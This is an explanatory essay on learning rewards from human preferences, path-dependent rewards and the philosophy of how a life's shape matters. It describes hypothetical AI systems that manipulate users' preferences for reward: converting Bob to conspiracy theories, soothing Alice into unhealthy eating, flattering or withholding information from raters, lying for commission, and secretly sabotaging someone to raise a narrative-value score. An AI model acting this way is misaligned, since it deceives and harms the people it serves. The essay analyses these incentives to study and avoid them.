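Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model is *identifiable*, which means that if people chose by regret, unlimited comparisons would be enough to find a reward with the same best behaviour as theirs. The standard model lacks this guarantee. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0, while a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so we can't tell from their choices whether they had a prize of 9 or 11 in mind.

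Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour. If the robot gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, its best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of single steps also can't reveal the discount factor, which was enough to put B ahead of A in the example of the lives.

The guarantee for regret requires people to know what the best behaviour would have been. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it goes left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that they value the left edge.

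Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own estimate of what will follow to the partial return:

score = rewards collected + what the person expects from the final state onwards

The learner fits the rewards and the expectations separately, so a person's false belief about the left edge becomes part of the expectations, not the rewards. In chess, the learner could learn that someone likes capturing the queen only because they think it leads to winning. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward learned this way matches the person's preferences over complete futures. But one of their two axioms is that some reward on states and actions expresses those preferences. Holists who accept Velleman's examples deny this for ordinary descriptions of a state.

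### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why systems trained on the assumption that people choose by partial return work so well, even if people don't choose that way. The partial return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the difference between the two paths' totals through the logistic formula. For partial return the number is a reward. For regret it is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best available action and negative for any other. So if people choose by regret, a developer who thinks a program is learning rewards is actually teaching it advantages.

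With perfect data, an agent that treats advantages as rewards will still behave as well as possible, and it will learn faster because it no longer has to look ahead. For example, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2.

Small errors in the learned scores can make the agent behave badly. If the best steps on some squares get +0.1 instead of 0, the agent may go round in a loop forever to collect the points. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even in a task where it would do better to carry on. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned scores as rewards with choosing the highest-scoring action at each step, over 1,080 simulated runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding steps after the end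 of an episode to the training data, with a reward of 0, brought the scores of the best actions closer to 0.

The mistake also matters to anyone who wants to know what people value. An advantage depends on the available alternatives, so a penalty for taking the long road may exist only because a shorter one was open, and it will be wrong once the shorter road closes. An advantage also combines what people dislike about a step with what they expect it to lead to. A low score for a lie could mean that people object to lying itself or that they expect customers to find out, and a designer who wants to penalize undiscovered lies needs to know which.

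### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test several ways of getting people to choose by partial return or by regret. They showed some people the partial return or regret of each clip and taught others to calculate it. In one version of the teaching experiment, people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged clips from an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. For another group, the researchers changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with one asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

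| Method | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | Small | Not significant |

Showing the figure isn't practical outside an experiment, since a developer who already knew the reward wouldn't need to learn it. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game because calculating it wore people out. In that experiment, untrained people's choices fit regret better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit partial return.

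Better agreement with the model didn't always produce a better reward. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the problems with identifiability. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to direct people's attention to where the van ended up, but it significantly moved them towards judging the van's decisions.

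Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is a fair description of what happened in the delivery game, because everyone had learned what a coin or a sheep was worth. Someone who misjudged a clip had therefore made a mistake by a standard they had accepted.

Nobody has given raters such a standard for lives. If a developer taught them to score each stage and add up the scores, those who prefer life A would label A and B equal. The loss would fall and the data would look cleaner, but the raters might still prefer A. Their training would remove their disagreement with atomism from the data without giving them any reason to change their minds.

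Asking a new question is more honest, because a holist can truthfully say which path has better immediate outcomes. But the answer is then only about immediate outcomes, and a developer who treats it as an overall verdict misreads it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting a separate set of answers for each question. One set could show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and another that buying a ticket is a poor decision. For the airline agents, a developer could ask whether the customer got what they wanted and, separately, whether the agent treated the customer properly.

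People's answers can also depend on what they think the answers will be used for. The same paper cites studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from their answers, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of.

### Reward models with a memory

Other researchers change the model instead of the people. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) gave the reward model a hidden memory that it updates at every step, so the reward for a step can depend on what came before. The model learns what to store in this memory from only the total score for each path.

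In one of their five tasks, an agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key elsewhere. The state records only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted total scores with an average squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the model with memory that did best overall. That model's memory consisted of two numbers. When the researchers plotted them, the moments before and after the agent picked up the key formed separate groups.

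Early and colleagues then added the learned memory to the state of the agent they were training. This step is essential, because agents that received the correct rewards without any memory did badly. Even with accurate rewards, an agent can't choose where to go next if its state doesn't include whether it has the key.

A program generated the labels in these experiments, so the results show that a model can recover a rule about the past when one exists, but not that people's judgements follow such rules. The model also learned from total scores, which carry more information than a choice between two paths. Early and colleagues point out that a hidden memory could represent either a real preference about order or a bias in how people add up their impressions. If raters follow the peak-end rule, a model like this can learn it, but its predictions won't show whether the rule reflects a preference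 or a bias.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use human judgements, though the humans were the researchers themselves. Their model gives each moment a reward that can depend on everything up to that point, and a weight that depends on the whole clip:

score of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

They compared it with a standard additive model and with a model that had a memory but weighted every moment equally. Each model learned from 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. They then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. The table gives average scores for navigation and movement and average success rates for handling objects.

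| Tasks | Reward written by the benchmark's designers | Additive model | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Handling objects | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

They also used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. The additive model failed at this. A robot in mid-air looks much the same on its first rotation as on its second, so the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed.

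A test by Kim and colleagues casts doubt on whether the table shows that people judge paths as wholes. They replaced the human judgements with those of a program that simply added up rewards. Their model still performed strongly, so some of its advantage must come from being easier to learn from. Memory alone didn't reliably help, since the model with equal weights did worse than the additive one at handling objects.

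The weights did pick out moments that seem important, such as when a robot turned towards the goal or fell on its back. But Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the comparisons, and they train the robot on the unweighted rewards. Suppose a model learns rewards equal to well-being and weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which match Fletcher's view that endings count for more. Life A scores 5.6 and life B scores 4.4, so the model correctly predicts that people prefer A. Without the weights, both lives total 20, so the trained system is indifferent between them. The rewards could capture the preference themselves, because they can also depend on the past, but a good fit to the comparisons doesn't guarantee that they will.

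Corrections also provide evidence about how judgements develop over time. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 occasions on which 120 people stopped a robot arm that was moving objects and showed it what to do instead. Earlier methods learned mainly from the new movement, but Wang and Fitzgerald also used the moments before people stepped in and tested two ideas about them. The first is that the robot's behaviour seems steadily worse until the person intervenes. The second, which borrows from the peak-end rule, is that it seems to improve, peak and then get worse.

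The steady decline worked better on both of Wang and Fitzgerald's tests. It gave a closer estimate of the goal the person had in mind, with a mismatch of 0.16 compared with 0.24 for the peak, and its predictions of when the person would intervene were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11. These results are weak evidence about the peak-end rule itself, because that rule describes how people look back on a finished episode, and the tests concerned when people lose patience with an unfinished one.

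The order of the values did carry information, since predictions of an intervention's timing got worse for five of the six models when Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the sequence leading up to it. But each value still applied to a single moment, and a separate program made the prediction from the sequence. The study shows that the timing of people's objections depends on how things have been going. It doesn't show whether a robot would behave better with this information, because the researchers didn't train one on these values.

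### What a language model's reward model can see

Reward models for language models, by contrast, usually read the whole response and then give it one score. Suppose two answers about cleaning a bathroom contain the same sentences, but one puts the warning against mixing the product with bleach before the instructions and the other puts it last. A reward that scored each sentence separately and added up the scores would rate them equally. A model that reads the full text can learn that the warning should come first, if its training data includes comparisons where the order affects which answer is preferred.

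In the terms of the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues, the whole response counts as a single action. The language model writes it one piece at a time but gets no reward until it finishes. Because each clip contains only one action, there is nothing to add up, so the contradiction that arose for lives A and B can't occur within a response.

A reward model can still score only what it receives, usually the conversation so far and the new response. Suppose one assistant checks a museum's website and another guesses, and both write that the museum opens at ten. Their responses get the same score because the texts are identical. In terms of regret, the guess was a poor decision that turned out well, but a rater can't penalize it without knowing it was a guess. Developers can add a record of searches and other actions to the text. Without that record, training discourages guessing only to the extent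 that raters catch the wrong guesses.

The standard reward for language models also leaves out what happens to the user afterwards. Knox and colleagues note that it doesn't take the next state as input, and in a conversation the next state is the user's reply. The reward therefore can't depend on whether the user understood the advice, let alone on whether the advice worked a month later.

Developers have also commonly trained each response as if nothing came after it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Suppose an assistant can either guess what a user means, scoring 5 now and 5 on its next response, or ask a question, scoring 3 now and 9 on its next response. Asking scores higher in total (12 against 10), but an assistant trained on one response at a time will guess.

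Knox and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation. If raters judge by regret, they already consider a response's likely consequences, so they will score the question above the guess and the assistant will learn to ask. This works only as far as raters can foresee those consequences, and the overseer's approval in MONA has the same limit.

The problems of comparing paths return when conversations get longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely used comparisons of whole conversations in training. Suppose an assistant promises in its second message to mention any fees, then quotes a price without them in its ninth. A reward model that reads the whole conversation can penalize the ninth message, but it scored the second before anyone could know whether the assistant would keep the promise.

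## Whose judgement of the path counts when people change or disagree?

When someone rates a path they have lived through, the path may have changed what they like. A system rewarded for the person's final satisfaction can therefore score higher by changing their preferences.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

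### A person with more than one set of scores

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to include the person's state of mind as well as the state of the world. The system's actions can change both. Each state of mind has its own scores for every action, including actions taken while the person is in a different state of mind.

In the running example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it stops, he returns to his original views.

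| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system converts him, although he would have hated the idea at the start.

### Which self should judge?

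Much depends on the choice of judge, as an invented example shows. A news app picks one kind of material and shows it to a reader for two weeks. She would give long articles 6 points each week. She would give quizzes 4 points in the first week and 9 in the second, once she is used to them. Gossip would get 0 in the first week and 10 in the second, once she is hooked.

| Material | Initial self judges both weeks | Each self judges its own week | Final self judges both weeks |
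|---|---|---|---|
| Long articles | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Quizzes | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9 = **13** | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Gossip | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Each judge picks something different, and the choice can also depend on how far ahead the app plans. If each self judges its own week, quizzes score higher over two weeks, but gossip scores higher over six, by 50 to 49. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases where a change in the person is permanent. If the changed person's average score can exceed the original person's best average, a system that adds up scores given at the time will gain from causing the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

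They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards almost any influence that leaves the person pleased |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Ignores improvements the system could help bring about |
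| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unanimous | Every version the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

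The final self is the easiest judge to exploit. Relying on its judgement would reward the system for converting Bob even if they interacted only once. Carroll and colleagues think language models are usually trained on something like this objective, because people rate a response after reading it. A response can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information. Recommender systems trained on clicks are closer to the real-time objective.

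Relying on the initial self doesn't rule out influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it and rate his life at −10 at every step. An assistant following the initial objective would still push him into poetry and keep him there. So would one following the natural shifts objective, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, an assistant following the initial objective would keep him one.

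A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to manipulate people slowly, but it still has an incentive to show them clickbait, which scores well now and disappoints them later. Planning further ahead can account for that disappointment, but can also create an incentive to influence people in other ways.

The unanimous objective accepts a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the accepted plans, the system then chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The first requirement rules out converting Bob. But if the reader would read long articles without the app, it also rules out quizzes, because her initial self gives quizzes 8 points and long articles 12. She might have been glad to discover quizzes. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change people, so forbidding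 influence can defeat its purpose.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious or make moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

All eight objectives still add up scores over time. If someone's preferences never change, the initial, final and real-time judges are the same person. If that person scores each stage by its well-being, lives A (2, 4, 6, 8) and B (8, 6, 4, 2) still tie at 20. Choosing a judge therefore doesn't decide whether order matters. A designer who accepts that order matters also still has to decide which judgement to use. Velleman separates the point of view of a moment from that of a whole life, but Parfit stressed that people always judge from some particular time, and someone who prefers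 an uphill life at 20 may not prefer it at 70.

### Why the origin of a preference matters

One of Carroll and colleagues' examples has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she feels energised and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would side with Diana's later judgement but with Bob's original one. A rule that uses only the scores and how they change has to treat the two cases alike. The example is debatable, since nudging Diana may be paternalistic, but any reason for treating her differently from Bob has to come from facts that the scores leave out.

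One such fact is how a preference came about. Imagine three people who say they don't want to go to university and are happy with their decision:

- Maya took a course for a year, talked to graduates and decided that she preferred carpentry.
- Tom's family could never have afforded it, and he gradually stopped wanting what he couldn't have.
- Leo spent months talking to a chatbot that falsely told him most graduates regret their degrees, because its owner earned a commission on apprenticeships.

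A reward based on their final preferences and satisfaction gives all three the same score. Yet Tom may have a complaint about his lack of opportunities, and Leo has one about the chatbot. An adviser should now respect Maya's decision, tell Tom about scholarships and correct what Leo believes. Because their pasts lead to different rankings of what to do next, the same state can't represent all three. Adding their current preferences to the state wouldn't distinguish them, since those are identical.

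A bad origin doesn't make a preference worthless. Someone who takes up swimming because an injury ended their running may come to love it, and nobody should try to talk them out of it. Leo might still choose carpentry after learning the truth. A designer can use the origin to judge how much the preference shows about what is good for someone, and whether anyone wronged them along the way.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging AI systems by how they shape people's preferences over time. They want preferences to develop in a way that is coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation, that people endorse on reflection, and that leaves people in control of their lives. They don't object to shaping preferences as such, since schools try to teach fairness and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Designers can't avoid shaping preferences by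 asking people what they want, because a question's framing can change the answer. The criteria need to work together, because a person who has been successfully manipulated may endorse the result on reflection.

Most current methods don't track any of this. Evolving social norms pose a similar problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways developers assume that preferences don't change. They may target a fixed set of values, or personalise an assistant to whatever preferences it currently infers.

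Some apparent changes are also noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person made 60 decisions per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six cases came up repeatedly, with the patients' details in a different order. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard.

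Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on people's choices made 5–16% more errors for the most unstable participants than for the stable ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection but ignore one that comes from tiredness. Choices alone often don't show which kind of change has occurred. A person who stops considering patients' drinking may have decided it is irrelevant, or may just want to finish the survey. Two weeks is also too short to show how people's moral views change over a lifetime.

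### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference can't be the final justification for what an assistant does. If a preference changes only because someone learns something, the assistant can aim at what that person would want if well informed, which would help Leo. But people also change through drift, deprivation or a deliberate decision to become different, and then the new preference may be no better informed than the old one.

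A designer could instead average the preferences a person has at different times, but would have to decide how much weight to give each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that this treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes them one person.

They propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, in their view, admits uncertainty about what someone wants. It helps people make informed decisions without pretending to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets people's values grow without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of others. Such an assistant could have reminded Alice of her earlier request and asked whether she had changed her mind, but it wouldn't have tried to soothe her worries to make her easier to please.

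Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. Developers usually ask raters to judge a response by a standard, whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than by what the raters want for themselves.

Someone who favours relying on preferences can reply that people also have preferences about how they change. Bob may want to revise his views only in response to good evidence, and Alice may want her assistant to hold her to her diet. A reward could reflect these wishes by scoring the change itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model in this way, since it can't yet express such wishes directly. Someone who favours preferences can also challenge the norms, because people have to decide what counts as manipulation or acceptable growth, and they will disagree. We would still need some way to combine their views.

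Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, develop a preference-based way to do that for systems that share out resources such as electricity or road space. Each person gives every outcome a cost, and an outcome can be a single state or a whole path. Three axioms then constrain the combined ranking:

- If everyone has a lower cost under one outcome, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's costs for those two.
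- Small errors in the costs don't suddenly reverse the ranking.

With at least three possible outcomes, these axioms imply that the combined ranking depends only on people's costs. People who care about the path can include it in their costs. But two paths that give everyone the same costs must rank equally, even if one involved manipulation that nobody now minds. The ranking also leaves out Tom's lack of opportunity if his cost reflects only how satisfied he feels.

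Hall and colleagues have the designer first decide what counts as well-being for each person, so the designer could choose a measure that counts the opportunities Tom never had as a loss. But that choice would be the kind of moral judgement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put into norms. For an assistant, norms have the practical advantage that a rater can check whether it reminded Alice of her request without deciding which Alice was right.

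### When two people discount differently

Even if nobody's preferences change, combining several people's preferences can require a path-dependent reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves this for people who discount the future at different rates. His example is one person's competing wishes to work and play, but his numbers also fit a couple who share a household robot.

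Each day, the robot can either cook a feast for Ben or repair the house for Ann. A feast is worth 0.5 to Ben, who halves the value of anything for each day he has to wait. A day of repairs is worth 0.3 to Ann, who takes off only 10% per day. On the first day, the robot gives them equal weight and adds up their values:

| Plan | Ben | Ann | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasts every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
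| Repairs every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One feast, then repairs | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Two feasts, then repairs | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is one feast followed by repairs. But on the second day, a robot that ignores the past faces the same table, so it cooks another feast and puts off the repairs again. It therefore cooks a feast every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis shows that this isn't a quirk of the numbers. He starts with these axioms:

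- Ann's, Ben's and the combined preferences all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- They are all *dynamically consistent*, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's own ranking.
- If Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference.
- The method works for any preferences they might have, and each of them can make a difference to the result.

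If the combined preference ignores the past, it can't satisfy all of these axioms. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the first and third axioms make it a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's values, with fixed weights. When Ben likes two futures equally but Ann doesn't, only Ann's view affects the combined preference between them, so a day's delay must shrink the gap in combined value to 90% of its size, as it does for her. When Ann likes two futures equally but Ben doesn't, the delay must shrink the gap to 50%. The combined preference can't discount the same day at both rates. If Ann and Ben had the same discount factor, an additive reward would work.

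Pitis solves the problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. On the second day, Ben's weight is 0.5 and Ann's is 0.9. Starting repairs is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another feast followed by repairs is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the robot starts the repairs as planned. Its state needs only one extra number per person.

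This is a mild kind of path dependence. With constant discount factors, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so the robot would need only a clock to track them. It needs to know more about the past if people's discount factors vary with what happens. The theorem also doesn't support Velleman's view of the two marriages, because Ann and Ben each judge their own futures with an ordinary additive reward, and the path dependence comes entirely from combining their rewards.

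The remedy also disadvantages Ben, whose weight falls to only about 0.3% of Ann's after ten days. On the first day he cared little about day eleven, but when it arrives he will want a feast as much as ever. Under dynamic consistency, the first day's preferences determine everything that follows, much as the initial objective does for a single person. Pitis thinks this counts against using dynamic consistency to plan for the distant future.

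He therefore suggests *historical discounting*, which mixes the weights carried over from the past with fresh ones at every step:

new weight = η × carried-over weight + (1 − η) × fresh weight

Here η is a number from 0 to 1. Pitis tests this in a version of his work-and-play example where the person gradually comes to value only occasional play. He compares the resulting plans by the first day's standards. With η = 1, the person plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20. With η = 0, they play for five days in a row before settling into playing every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. With η = 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. This last plan gives the later selves the occasional play they want, and the first day's self loses about 3% of the possible value.

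## What can go wrong when the path itself is rewarded?

When a reward depends on the whole path, a system can raise its score by changing any part of that path, including parts people only wanted it to consider. The simplest example is a bonus for improvement, which a system can earn by making a life worse at the start so that it gets better later.

On the simple improvement view, where k is the bonus for each point of well-being gained:

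score = sum of levels + k × (last level − first level)

Suppose k is 2, and a system that maximises this score can affect someone's childhood but not the rest of their life.

| Life | Sum | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5, 8 | 20 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 32 |
| 5, 5, 5, 8 | 23 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 29 |

The system will choose the worse childhood, although no moment of that life is better. Lowering the first level by one point reduces the sum by 1 and raises the bonus by k, so harming the child increases the total reward whenever k is above 1.

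Glasgow's limit on the value of a life's shape keeps k below 1, so making the beginning worse never raises the score by itself. But the system could still raise the score by making childhood worse in exchange for a better old age. With k = 0.5, a point at the first stage adds 0.5 to the score and a point at the last stage adds 1.5, so the system would take up to three points from childhood to add one to old age. It would turn 5, 5, 5, 5, which scores 20, into 2.5, 5, 5, 6, which scores 20.25. With k = 0.9, it would take up to 19 points from childhood to add one to old age. People who think improvement matters might accept some trades like these, but surely not 19 points for one.

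A dip in the middle of a life adds nothing to the score under this formula, because the intermediate levels cancel. But a dip can raise the score if gains count for much more than losses. Suppose each point gained adds 2 and each point lost subtracts 0.5. A life of 5, 5, 5, 5 still scores 20, but 5, 3, 5, 5 scores 18 − 1 + 4 = 21. The system can therefore earn a higher reward by making someone worse off for a while and then letting them recover.

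Fletcher thinks endings count for more, but a system rewarded according to his view would never gain by making the start of a life worse. However, he accepts that a mildly good extra stage can make a life worse, so a system that also controlled how long a life lasted could earn more reward by ending it at a peak.

A designer can catch the cruder versions of this problem by lowering the levels one at a time and checking whether the score ever rises. This test would have flagged k = 2 and the rewarded dip, but not the trade of 19 points for one or the early death.

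### Would it pay to cause hardship that someone can redeem?

On narrative views, redeemed hardship is valuable, rather than an upward slope in itself, but Fletcher means his objection to apply to these views too. He imagines someone who decides to make the first half of their adult life slightly worse so that their life as a whole will slope upwards. They go home early from parties and read slightly less enjoyable books. Fletcher thinks they have no reason to do this, and the problem can't be interference in someone else's life, because they are changing only their own.

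Narrativists have a good answer to this case. Dull books and missed parties don't contribute to the person's later success, so the success doesn't redeem them.

Hardship that does contribute to success is more of a problem. Kauppinen mentions an alcoholic who has to hit rock bottom to realise that family matters more than the next high. He also tentatively suggests that if someone fails at everything for reasons beyond their control and then succeeds as a cook, the earlier failures may make that success more deserved, and so better for them. A system that maximised narrative value might then have a reason to arrange such failures.

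Under Kauppinen's formula (contribution × value of the goal × desert), a system could increase total value by secretly putting an obstacle in someone's way. Suppose a politician's campaign contributes 0.5 to a goal worth 10, and her desert is 0.5. The campaign is worth 2.5. If the system sabotages her and she overcomes the obstacle by working harder and more cleverly, her desert might rise to 0.8 and the campaign's value to 4. Kauppinen counts events that hinder a goal negatively, and more so when success is more deserved. If the obstacle's contribution is −0.1, its value is −0.8. The total is then 3.2, which is 0.7 more than without the sabotage. This is a net gain if the sabotage reduces her well-being at the time by less than 0.7.

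Kauppinen could reply that success doesn't redeem hardship that someone else has staged. The politician thinks she beat the odds, but a machine arranged her obstacles so that she would overcome them. Teachers and coaches also set obstacles for people to overcome, yet a pupil who masters a difficult piano piece has still achieved something. The difference seems to be that the pupil knows about the arrangement and has agreed to it. If so, the state has to record who caused a hardship and whether the person consented to it.

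One could also reply that this kind of value belongs to people as they shape their own lives. You may have a reason to walk up a mountain instead of taking the cable car, but that gives nobody else a reason to break the cable car. Fletcher would object that parents may interfere in a child's life when the interference benefits the child. If redeemed hardship is a benefit, it is hard to see why parents shouldn't provide some. Defenders of this reply have to say that people can produce this benefit only in their own lives.

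Liu's *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* describes a group of views on which the overall structure of a life matters only if the person cares about it. A reward based on these views would protect people who would rather have an easy life, but it would also give a system a reason to persuade them that suffering is meaningful. Fletcher mentions Ian Dunkle's rival proposal that growth, not redemption, is what matters in these cases. If hardship is only a means to growth, a system should look for a gentler one.

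A designer can avoid much of the problem by scoring redeemed hardship above unredeemed hardship but below no hardship at all. This is consistent with Velleman's example of the two marriages, because preferring the redeemed marriage to the replaced one doesn't commit him to preferring either life to one without the ten bad years. A reward could, for example, give 0 for no hardship, −2 for hardship that later success redeems and −5 for unredeemed hardship. A system trained on these scores would help people make something of their troubles but would never gain by causing them. The reward would undervalue challenges that people choose for themselves, such as climbing the mountain on foot, unless the designer exempted those.

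### Is past effort a reason to carry on?

If later success redeems earlier effort, having made the effort gives you a reason to continue. Economists and psychologists usually call this reasoning the *sunk-cost fallacy*. A sunk cost is time, money or effort that you have already spent and can't get back. *No Time to Waste*, a set of psychological studies, states the standard objection that rational people decide by future consequences, and that nothing you do now will recover a sunk cost.

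Everyone agrees that the past can matter in other ways. Kauppinen gives two examples in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*. If you are thinking of taking a less demanding job, you should remember your large mortgage, because you will still have to repay it. If your last diets failed, the next one probably will too. In both cases, the past matters only because it affects the future or helps you predict it.

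In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore defends the stronger claim that redeeming our sacrifices benefits us separately from whatever we gain by them. Someone who makes sacrifices in order to become rich benefits from the riches, but they get the separate benefit only if the riches are an achievement, so a lottery win wouldn't do. Portmore counts it in favour of this view that it explains how honouring "sunk costs" can be rational.

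Kauppinen accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational but denies that every past investment is sunk. You can't get back the years you spent on a novel, but you can still affect whether they led to anything. Kauppinen calls this changing their *teleological significance*, roughly what they contribute to your excellence as an agent who pursues goals over time.

Critics will say that this only gives the sunk cost fallacy a better name. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), a discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, one contributor distinguishes choosing a plan and sticking to it from deciding halfway through to continue because of what you have already put in. He writes that many opponents of purely forward-looking decision theory recommend the first, but few recommend the second.

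The experimental evidence doesn't settle the matter. *No Time to Waste* reports that people are less prone to the sunk-cost fallacy when they imagine they don't have long to live. Perhaps having less time makes them more careful not to waste it. But someone with little time left also has less chance of redeeming what they have already put in, so Portmore could expect the same result.

A bonus for redeemed effort can trap a system that maximises it. Suppose each year of work on a project costs 2 points and has a 10% chance of finishing it. Finishing is worth 10 points, plus 1 point for every earlier year of work. Success takes ten years on average, so the expected cost is always 20. Without the bonus, the prize is only 10 and the system should quit at any point. With the bonus, the calculation depends on when the system makes it:

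| Years already spent | Expected prize | Expected cost | Expected gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 20 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 + 2 + 9 = 21 | 20 | +1 |
| 10 | 10 + 10 + 9 = 29 | 20 | +9 |

The system shouldn't start the project, but once it is two years in, it should never give up, and each failed year gives it more reason to continue. Capping the bonus at 5 points would prevent this, because success could then earn at most 15 points.

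Kauppinen's version gives less reason to stick with the original project, because he thinks a different project can also redeem past effort. In one of his examples, someone campaigns for the Green Party because it supports a basic income. When that fails, they run a media campaign that persuades the Conservative leadership to adopt the idea. A bonus for using past effort well would therefore often favour a change of plan, unlike a bonus for finishing the original project, which would be much easier to program.

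### Good-looking steps that lead to wrong answers

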